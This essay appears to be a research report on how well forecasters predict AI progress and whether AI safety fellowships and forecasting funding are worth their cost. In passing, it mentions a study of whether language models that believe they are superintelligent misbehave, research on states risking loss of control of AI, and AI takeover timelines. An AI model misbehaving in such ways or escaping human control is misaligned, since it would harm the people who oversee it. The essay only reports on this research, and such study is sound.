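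Working in a team helped more than training did. In the second year, for forecasts made during the first week of a question, people working alone scored 0.46 without training and 0.42 with it (lower is better). Team members without training scored 0.38, and training made no clear difference to teams at that early stage. The superforecasters, who were the best 2% from the first year, scored 0.25. They didn't slip back towards the average, as they would have if they had just been lucky. Mellers and colleagues had put them in teams with each other, so it's unclear how much of their lead came from talent rather than good colleagues. Either way, a programme that aims to produce accurate forecasts should probably look at applicants' past scores.

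In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of their lessons they had used. Forecasts that relied on a reference class were the most accurate. Using the lessons about politics, such as identifying powerful people and what they want, had no clear link with accuracy. This is a slight reason to doubt that AI futurism reading lists improve forecasts, since they mostly teach facts and arguments about the subject. But a few minutes on political institutions is very different from a month of reading, and forecasters may have used reference classes mainly on questions that had good ones.

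Chang and colleagues also found that people who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate, and that people who updated each forecast more often did better. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years, and none stayed open for longer than 418. The trials therefore can't show whether training helps with a forecast about 2036.

### From politics to AI

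Good forecasters have found AI progress difficult to predict even a year or two ahead. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes forecasts of several AI benchmark scores that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly high, but a Google model reached 50.3% in 2022. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted even less progress than he did.

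One reader of *AI forecasting one year in*, a review of those forecasts, suggested that the speed at which scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release might have been a helpful reference class. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to thinking of this reference class only afterwards.

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result for MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. By the time he made these forecasts, he had seen one bad miss and taught his first forecasting course. Either might have helped, but two results are too few to rule out luck.

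The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test in 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

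| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. So the people with the best records of forecasting politics did worse here than people who knew the subject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong.

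The forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so their errors weren't simply due to caution about technology. For 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50 a kilogram and experts $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports teaching students to combine forecasts, though the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

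The Forecasting Research Institute also used the tournament to check whether people who are accurate about the near future agree about the distant future, and found that they don't. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was by 2100, so these scores give students little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust. A better test is due in 2030, when a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists resolves. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

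### Two answers that don't fit together

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public as part of a three-year project, as its *Introducing LEAP* explains. The institute revised its first report after readers found an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's answers, so even professional survey designers can have trouble with wording.

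In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was the average pace since 2019. At the four-month pace that Kokotajlo was using that spring, the horizon would pass six hours by the end of the year. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart shortly before the survey closed, so some respondents may have had newer information than others.

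The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. Combined with the forecasts for 2026, the experts' answer implies that each doubling would suddenly start to take two and a half to three years, and the public's implies more than seven. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, and a slowdown is possible, but the implied slowdown is so large that many respondents probably never compared their answers. A teacher could show students how to make this check in a few minutes, and they could benefit from it without waiting until 2030.

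### How people in the field have done

The closest thing to a test of the AI futures community is a survey by AI Digest, an online publication, in which people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had worked in or studied AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they resembled the people who apply to these programmes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

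| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
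| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, a much better record than the superforecasters had on AI in 2022. But some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

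They did worse on revenue. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion. Of the optional 80% intervals, only 58% of those for revenue contained the answer, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three risk categories. It raised all three, including the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where the median forecast was only 30%. A question about a fourth category, persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

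People close to the field graded the remaining ten questions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. Among his colleagues who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, though Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. Ajeya Cotra came third.

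Larsen is a former Astra fellow, so his result is mildly encouraging for the fellowship. But he had also spent months working on *AI 2027*, and might have done as well without Astra. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later, but it didn't compare respondents who had been through a programme with those who hadn't.

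If people with early and late dates are equally good at predicting next year's benchmark scores, those scores can't show which group is right about the date. The comparison between the two groups is therefore a good reason to reject what the AI Futures Project calls a naive reading, that AI is on track for the group's median date of 2030 because the group was about right on benchmarks.

### Grading *AI 2027*

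The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction about 2025, it estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was roughly 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion. SWE-bench scores were behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85%.

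There were only 15 such predictions, and seven were about computing power. The graders averaged by category to stop computing power from dominating. This gave a less flattering result than the mean of all 15, which was 75%, or the median, which was 84%. For time horizons, they could choose between two baselines. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

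The team found that most of its descriptive predictions were on pace, but these were harder to grade. In the story, one company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the team put the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how it could grade that without saying which company was in front. Another pointed out that a prediction made in April 2025 about the middle of that year looked only a few months ahead. The team had always expected AI to take somewhat longer than in the story, so a grade of 65% doesn't mean that its actual forecasts were wrong by a third.

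The grade also went out of date quickly. In early 2026 the team thought AI was speeding up research less than in the scenario, though the data were poor. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would have moved its 2027 takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, which they called "very unexpected". A year of results is a poor basis for grading anyone's view of takeoff if even specialists who track the speed-up every quarter can be this surprised by it.

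Some forecasts for 2026 have already failed, including Cotra's for METR's time horizon. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed ten of her other predictions five months early because she thought one of them, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had failed. When she checked, the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed. AI Digest's second survey, which closed in January 2026, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Its questions run until the end of the year.

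### A trial that could answer the question

None of these results compares people who took an AI futurism programme with similar people who didn't. A researcher could make that comparison, but not with MATS or Astra alone, because they take too few people. In the last two years of the Good Judgment trials, the trained and untrained groups differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, a researcher would need about 175 people in each group.

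A cheap online course such as Lens Academy's could reach that number. If 350 people applied, the organisers could pick half at random to do the readings and discussions from Redwood's list, and separately pick half at random to make scored forecasts every week. This would produce four groups of about 88: readings only, forecasting only, both, and neither. The last group would take the course the following year. Both comparisons would use all 350 people, so the researcher could measure the effects of the readings and the practice separately without recruiting twice as many. Paying everyone $150 to finish, as the Good Judgment Project did in its first year, would cost about $52,500.

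A study could test this by asking everyone the same 40 questions about AI before and after the course, all due to resolve within a year. Someone with no stake in the course should write the questions and judge how they resolve. The researcher should report results for everyone, including those who dropped out, and check whether the trained students beat a simple extrapolation, since the forecasters in the persuasion tournament didn't.

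The hardest problem is that a course can change how fast students expect AI to progress without making them better forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Over that period, a course that persuaded students to believe company leaders would have improved their scores, even if it taught them nothing else.

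Suppose students give 50% to each of ten questions about whether AI will reach some milestone by December, and a course moves them to 70%. If eight of the milestones happen, their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.17. If only three happen, it worsens to 0.37. Because the same course could look helpful in one year and harmful in another, the trial should run for several years and include questions on which enthusiasts tend to guess too low, such as public concern about AI. It could also test whether students' long-range answers are consistent with each other, which the expert panel's were not.

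### When AI makes the forecasts

A researcher running this trial would also have to decide whether students may use AI, since anyone can now ask a language model for a probability. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which tests such forecasts on a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions. The questions are all about future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

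Comparisons between AI and human forecasters go out of date quickly. In early 2025, professional forecasters were still well ahead of the bots in Metaculus's tournaments. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, concluded that the underlying language model matters most and that clever instructions add little. One of their own bots, which ran on GPT-4o, came fourth in a tournament in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next and 44th, or second to last, in the one after that. The models of early 2025 are now out of date too, so the professionals' lead then doesn't show who would win today. Some results that favour AI are also weak. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) mentions a study in which the combined forecasts of several models rivalled those of a human crowd, but on only 30 questions.

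The best forecasting bots use methods that students learn in forecasting courses. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, and bots that drew on more sources of research tended to score higher. Correcting poorly calibrated probabilities also helped. Good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Software can therefore do much of the routine searching, averaging and adjusting, and a student who spends a whole course practising these tasks may learn a skill that a cheap program can match.

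Students still need to know enough to notice when a forecasting bot is wrong. Metaculus's bots are instructed to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for forecasting missile tests but would have been bad advice for forecasting progress on the MATH benchmark in 2021, so someone has to recognise when it applies. A bot's record on short-term questions is also no better a guide to how well it forecasts AGI than a person's record would be.

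Programmes could therefore spend less time on producing probabilities and more on writing questions that will have clear answers, checking that forecasts for different years are consistent, and judging how far to trust evidence such as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Calibration practice is still worth including, because it takes only a few hours and students need some way to tell when their own forecasts, or a model's, are too confident. Students could also answer a sample of ForecastBench questions before seeing the models' forecasts, so that those who can't beat the models learn when to defer to them.

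## Who pays for the training, and is the money well spent?

Fellows at Astra and MATS pay nothing and receive a stipend, so someone else covers the cost. The best-known donor in this field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than the year before.

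Coefficient Giving has funded both forecasting and training, but mostly through separate grants. Critics of forecasting grants have mainly been concerned with websites and research institutes, so their arguments don't always apply to fellowships.

### The Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy's staff had long predicted the results of their own grants, and its AI governance team had funded Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and ARLIS, an intelligence and security laboratory at the University of Maryland. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting had become a separate grantmaking area with two full-time staff. He wanted to improve high-stakes decisions, either by persuading more decision-makers to use forecasts or by supplying accurate forecasts on questions that could affect their choices. He was still unsure which kind of project was most promising.

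The fund supported platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to promote the use of forecasting in important decisions. Coefficient Giving doesn't list training for newcomers among these, although the projects to promote forecasting could include teaching officials how to use it.

The fund's last call for proposals was mostly about software. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered about $8 million to $10 million in total, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project, for AI that could forecast or help people reason soundly. The fund's staff expected AI to match or beat top superforecasters soon, perhaps before 2030, which would make forecasts much cheaper. A funder who expects that has little reason to train more people to answer routine questions.

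The fund's staff also wanted forecasts that help people decide what to do. They pointed out that if a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people won't know what to do differently. A forecast of emissions with and without a carbon tax is more useful. The Berkeley exercises on Covid cases and the weight room are closer to the election example. Students get good practice from them but don't learn how to choose a question that matters to a decision-maker.

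Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer proposals than planned. It closed the fund on 30 March, but says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The fund's page gives neither a total nor a reason for the closure, which the chief executive didn't mention in his annual letter of 12 March. One outside tally puts the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving directed that year.

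Some small projects have lost funding. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) says that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed. QURI, which makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, stopped developing new tools after about seven years. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, its founder says he was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which he thought would do more good. He had also found it hard to raise money, though he usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and then the Forecasting Fund, had closed fairly quickly.

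### Who pays to train people

Coefficient Giving also has a standing call for proposals for fellowships, courses, workshops and similar programmes related to global catastrophic risks, and assesses proposals as they arrive. The programmes can be for people at any career stage. CSDE, a demography centre at the University of Washington that advertised the call, lists forecasting among the eligible subjects. A programme like Astra or MATS would fit this call much better than it would have fitted the Forecasting Fund's.

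In 2019 Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the summer programme that became MATS, for $250,000. Students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had started the programme as a side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. Coefficient Giving's chief executive presents it as an early bet that succeeded, and discloses that his wife has worked at MATS since December 2025. However, he is praising MATS as a source of AI safety researchers, and only one of its seven tracks is about strategy and forecasting.

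Thirteen of the 34 mentors listed for Astra's strategy stream are Coefficient Giving staff. That is a close connection, but it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving pays the stipends. OpenAI and Anthropic also run safety fellowships with Constellation, but those are for empirical research.

EA Funds, another donor in this field, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported QURI, and replacing it with a fund that has full-time staff. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will concentrate on technical AI safety and governance, but will also support forecasting and field-building (recruiting and training people for a field). QURI has also received support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

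Much more money may be coming. A manager of the old fund writes in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders are looking for ways to use billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The money could pay for many more fellowships. People whose wealth depends on AI companies would then be paying for research on how dangerous those companies' products might become.

Governments have mostly paid for forecasting training that isn't about AGI. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project tested its 45-minute training. Berkeley and the University of Georgia are public universities, so taxpayers probably share the cost of their forecasting courses with students.

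Students pay the full price mainly for courses run by futurists, such as Singularity's at $15,900 or American University's at $4,000. Lens Academy's course is free, and if each extra student really costs less than $10, it could grow a lot without a large donor.

### What one Astra fellow costs

A strategy fellow at Astra receives $44,000 in stipend and travel money. Constellation also pays staff and provides an office. The first two figures in the table below come from Constellation, and the others are guesses.

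| Item | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|
| Stipend, five months at $8,400 | $42,000 |
| Travel | $2,000 |
| Research manager, at $150,000 a year shared by eight fellows | $7,800 |
| Desk, meals and events, at $1,500 a month | $7,500 |
| Selection and administration | $5,000 |
| Total | $64,300 |

Mentors' time is also a cost, even if their employers pay for it. Three hours a week for 22 weeks at $100 an hour adds $6,600, for a total of about $71,000.

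The fellow also does five months of research. If that research is worth the $44,000 she receives, the training itself costs about $27,000. If nobody uses the research, the training has to be worth the full $71,000. So the value of the fellowship depends heavily on whether her mentor gives her a project that someone needs.

Forecasting platforms have received much larger sums. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026) records a $5.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Metaculus in May 2022, which would pay for about 77 Astra fellows at $71,000 each. The comparison doesn't show which was the better use of money, because many thousands of people can use a website and it remains available after the fellowships end.

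Grants for platforms can also be partly grants for people. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) describes a four-month, $200,000 grant to the three founders of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. That is about $16,700 per person per month, twice Astra's stipend. One of the grantmaker's main reasons was that the grant would get three very good engineers to work on problems he cared about. Donors often give the same reason for funding fellowships.

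### Abramovitch's case against funding forecasting

Soon after the Forecasting Fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch argued that its kind of grantmaking should stop. He was addressing donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars betting on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

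Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, estimates that the movement has spent close to $100 million on forecasting, which he thinks is enough to expect clear results by now. Donors can point to hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages because of animal welfare campaigns, and to lives saved by malaria nets, but he can't find a case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something important. Even if donors saw the funding as a gamble that would probably fail but might bring enormous benefits, he argues that they have to stop when the benefits don't come.

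He also thinks forecasters begin with a tool and look for decisions to use it on, when they should start with a problem and ask which tools would help. If forecasts were useful, he would expect donors to spend most of their money on forecasting teams or on answers to important questions, but most of it has gone to platforms and tools. He suspects donors keep funding forecasting because it has become part of their community's culture. It's fun, and someone who moves a prediction market from 57% to 53% can feel she has improved the world.

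The $100 million is a rough figure. Abramovitch wrote that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, had received millions, but he agreed to correct the post after the centre denied this. One mistake about a small organisation doesn't change his argument much, since he attributes tens of millions to the Forecasting Research Institute alone. A bigger weakness in his argument is that good forecasts would often leave no visible result. For example, a minister who drops a bad policy after reading a forecast may never tell anyone why.

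When Abramovitch asked for one concrete decision that a prediction market had changed, a commenter said he had used markets on nuclear war to decide when people should evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and what emergency supplies to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but didn't change his mind.

Another commenter pointed out that such a market would understate the danger, because nobody can spend their winnings if civilisation collapses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a nuclear weapon will destroy a city, and a one in four chance that civilisation collapses if it does. Traders who care only about money will ignore the 2.5% of cases in which it becomes worthless. In the remaining 97.5%, the chance of an attack is 7.5/97.5, so the price will settle at roughly 7.7%. Someone who planned to evacuate when the price reached 10% would not leave until the true risk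 was about 13%. Good training could help by teaching people who use a market when its price isn't simply a probability.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute says in reply

The institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He disclosed his interest, agreed with many of Abramovitch's concerns, and said the effect of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. But he thinks the research has already been useful and will become more so.

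His main claim is that much of the institute's influence is confidential, so he can't share many of the details. He says it has informed AI companies' decisions about which safeguards their models need as they become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies.

Inventing these claims would be risky, so outsiders can give them some weight, but not much. An AI company's use of forecasts is a benefit only if the forecasts led the company to make a better decision. Outsiders can't check this without the details, and the institute has shown its case studies mainly to its funders. One of those funders, Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund but continues some grants. This might mean that it values a few organisations more than the field as a whole, or just that it wanted different staff to make the grants.

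Rosenberg also gives an example that is easier to check. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters expected most existing AI benchmarks to saturate within a few years. He says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better benchmarks, and that its public call cites the tournament. The forecast did help to direct funding, but the example is slightly awkward because the funder was also paying for forecasting research. The forecast was also useful without being very accurate, since the same forecasters badly underestimated how fast scores would rise on some of those benchmarks.

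He would rather donors compared the institute with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI than with charities that distribute malaria nets. He argues that donors and governments are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so it makes sense to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. The comparison seems fair, but it sets a low standard, since he himself finds most attempts to evaluate think tanks disappointing.

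The head of the Swift Centre took a third position. He thinks forecasting has probably had too much money, and that donors wasted most of it on platforms and research when they should have paid for people to work directly with decision-makers. The centre earns most of its income from such work, and says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team. Clients spending their own money on forecasts is better evidence of demand than a grant would be, but it is weaker evidence of benefit, since executives also pay for Singularity's course.

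### Which of these arguments apply to training

Abramovitch mentions teaching only briefly, and he doesn't list MATS, Astra or any reading group among the recipients of the $100 million. His arguments apply to platforms and training to different degrees:

| Argument | Platforms and markets | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors will pay for it anyway | Mostly true of popular subjects; Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions | True of executive courses, but not of fellowships |
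| Donors have spent enough to expect results | Applies directly | Hard to apply, because nobody has separated out the spending on training |
| Forecasting is an enjoyable game | Applies to many of the questions people bet on | Applies to course leaderboards more than to research projects |
| People start with the tool, not the problem | Applies to general-purpose platforms | Applies to general forecasting courses, less to fellows who work on a mentor's problem |
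| Nobody can show that decisions improved | Applies, with a few disputed exceptions | Applies at least as strongly |

One commenter asked Abramovitch whether he meant only the kind of forecasting in which many people each spend a little time on a precise question. The commenter was not very impressed by its record either, but was much more excited about work like *AI 2027*, where most of the value comes from deep thinking and new concepts. Abramovitch said he mostly meant the first kind but included *AI 2027* because he expects its aggressive predictions to be wrong.

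The distinction matters for fellowships because a fellow at the AI Futures Project is much more likely to write a scenario than to bet on hundreds of questions. It doesn't fully answer Abramovitch, though. He asks what anyone did differently after reading a forecast, and a donor could ask the same about a scenario.

Rosenberg's evidence does little to support the case for training either. The institute mostly surveys experts and superforecasters, and he doesn't claim that a fellowship or course improved their answers. His strongest point for training is that forecasts of AGI already influence many people's careers. A student deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate will use some estimate of when AGI might arrive, even if she has never examined it. If a free course helps her notice that her estimate rests on one scenario and might be off by ten years, it is probably worth 30 hours of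 her time.

Fellowships have to meet a higher standard because they cost much more. Their best-known success is *AI 2027*, which two fellows started in Astra's first round. At the present stipend, three months' pay for the 20 or so places in that round would come to about $500,000. A donor who values *AI 2027* highly might consider that cheap, though Astra deserves only part of the credit because Kokotajlo already wanted to write it. If the fellowship raised the chance that someone would write it from 60% to 80%, the donor can credit the fellowship with a fifth of the report's value, plus the value of whatever the other fellows produced.

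Another defence of fellowships is that their graduates could help donors spend other money better. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. If one strategist made those grants 0.1% more effective, the gain would be worth $157,000, more than twice the estimated cost of training her. But nobody could measure such a small improvement, and a donor could use the same calculation to defend almost anything.

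Coefficient Giving's own need for such people is better evidence. In 2025 it lost Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving researchers on AI strategy. Its chief executive says it now needs people who can turn big-picture research into plans for grants, and that a good theoretical paper is still far from a funding plan. That's a reason to train people to do this work, though a fellow could write an excellent scenario without learning how to turn it into a funding plan.

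Donors could find out more for fairly little money. Paying 350 people to finish a randomised trial of an online course would cost about $52,500, less than the estimated full cost of one Astra fellow. Fellowships are harder to test, but MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many of those it rejects must be about as good as the last few it admits. In each round, it could give places by lottery to 20 of 40 borderline applicants and compare the work of both groups two years later. It would need nine rounds to reach 350 people, and far more if it counted only the forecasting streams. Even the first few rounds would show whether the applicants who didn't get places found another way to do the same work.

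## Where do the graduates go, and do the programmes narrow opinion?

Until someone runs such a lottery, the main public evidence about fellowships is what their graduates do next. Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, for employers such as Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. It doesn't give the cohort's size, but it had advertised about 20 places. If it filled them all, over 80% would be at least 17 people.

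The same percentage appears in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and in its call for strategy fellows, with no separate figure for either group, so someone who hopes to forecast AI can't tell how earlier fellows with that aim have done. *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, says 80% "landed" full-time roles after Astra. Unlike Constellation's own wording, that would count a fellow who took a job in AI safety and left it a year later.

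MATS counts 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Elsewhere, it limits the claim to people who graduated before 2025, which leaves out those who have had the least time to find a job. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, an older follow-up, reports that 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some related work. That result is less flattering, especially since MATS had selected these scholars twice, once for the main programme and once for the extension.

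IAPS gives no placement rate for its first fellowship, in 2024, but it describes what each of the 12 fellows did next. By a rough count, 11 had some work in AI policy lined up, but only six had moved, or were about to move, into a new staff job. Two of the others were staying with their existing employers. The placement rate is therefore 92% if any AI policy work counts, or 50% if only new staff jobs do. One of the 12, Romeo Dean, went into forecasting.

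Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest count, covering 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and IAPS but not Astra. He estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety, but he had no formal definition of what counted and told a reader he had been "eyeballing it". He could count only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to do so. About one in nine fellows had gone on to another fellowship.

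Another reader asked how many had gone to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, leaving out those explicitly on safety teams. A programme that wants to reduce the danger from AI should probably report that number too, since some of those 30 may be making AI more capable.

### What the training added

Even an accurate 80% figure wouldn't show how much a fellowship affected where its graduates work, because programmes choose people who already want to do this work. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 round, and about 120 received offers. MATS asks for "strong motivation to contribute to AI safety" and evidence of ability. Astra looks for people who want to move into a full-time AI safety role or start an organisation. Many applicants who meet those standards would have found a job in the field without a fellowship.

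Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows at a cost of $71,000 each, the estimate for an Astra strategy fellow, and 80 of them end up in AI safety. It would advertise the same 80% however many of them would have got there without the fellowship. If 40 of the 80 would have, the programme added 40 people at about $178,000 each. If 75 would have, it added five at about $1.4 million each.

If an employer such as METR would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, placing a fellow there changes who works there more than how much work gets done. This displacement is less of a concern where candidates are scarce, as Constellation says strategists are.

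Some fellowships may mainly help people get jobs sooner. In a testimonial that Constellation published, Alex Mallen, who held its separate Visiting Fellowship, says he probably wouldn't otherwise have got his job at Redwood, "at least not within the year". A year is a minor gain in most careers, but a significant one for someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about what had helped them and got 123 replies. The most common answer was greater skill at research or technical work, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Together, the last three had more than twice as many mentions as skill, so MATS may help people as much by vouching for them as by teaching them.

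The survey is weak evidence of where graduates end up working, though, because alumni chose whether to reply and successful ones were probably more likely to. In one recent cohort, the analysis counted 94% of 18 respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier laboratory, so the categories must overlap in a way it doesn't explain.

### From trainee to mentor

Dean went from trainee to mentor in about two years. He helped lead Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, and spent early 2024 at Astra. Later that year, at IAPS, he and a former US government analyst studied how well world powers could monitor each other's AI development. He then joined the AI Futures Project and now mentors Astra fellows.

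Brendan Halstead is perhaps the clearest case of a trainee who became a professional forecaster. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* describes him as a MATS scholar with the AI Futures Project who had built a growth model of AI capabilities. He had also studied when a state might rationally pursue more powerful AI for military advantage despite the risk of losing control of it. By the summer of 2026, he was a co-author of the project's timelines updates.

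Other graduates went into policy and management. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, and now runs a team there and mentors in Astra's empirical stream. Dave Banerjee researched the cost of hacking an Nvidia chip in one programme, and in another, a five-week alignment bootcamp, he studied whether language models that believe they are superintelligent misbehave. He then held fellowships at GovAI and IAPS. He is now a researcher at IAPS, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, and Constellation lists him as an Astra mentor.

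Apart from IAPS's 2024 list, these are mostly careers that the programmes chose to publicise, so they show what graduates can go on to do but not how typical those careers are.

### The same people in several roles

Constellation tells applicants that it expects many fellows to join organisations that take part in Astra, so a mentor is often also a possible employer. At IAPS in 2024, three fellows worked on projects at The Future Society, a policy organisation, and all three then joined its staff.

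| Organisation | What its people have written | Where they mentor | Former trainees on its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* and the timelines model in Redwood's first week | Astra, MATS | Dean, Halstead, Larsen |
| Redwood Research | The reading list and some of the readings on it | Astra, MATS | Bhatt, Mallen |
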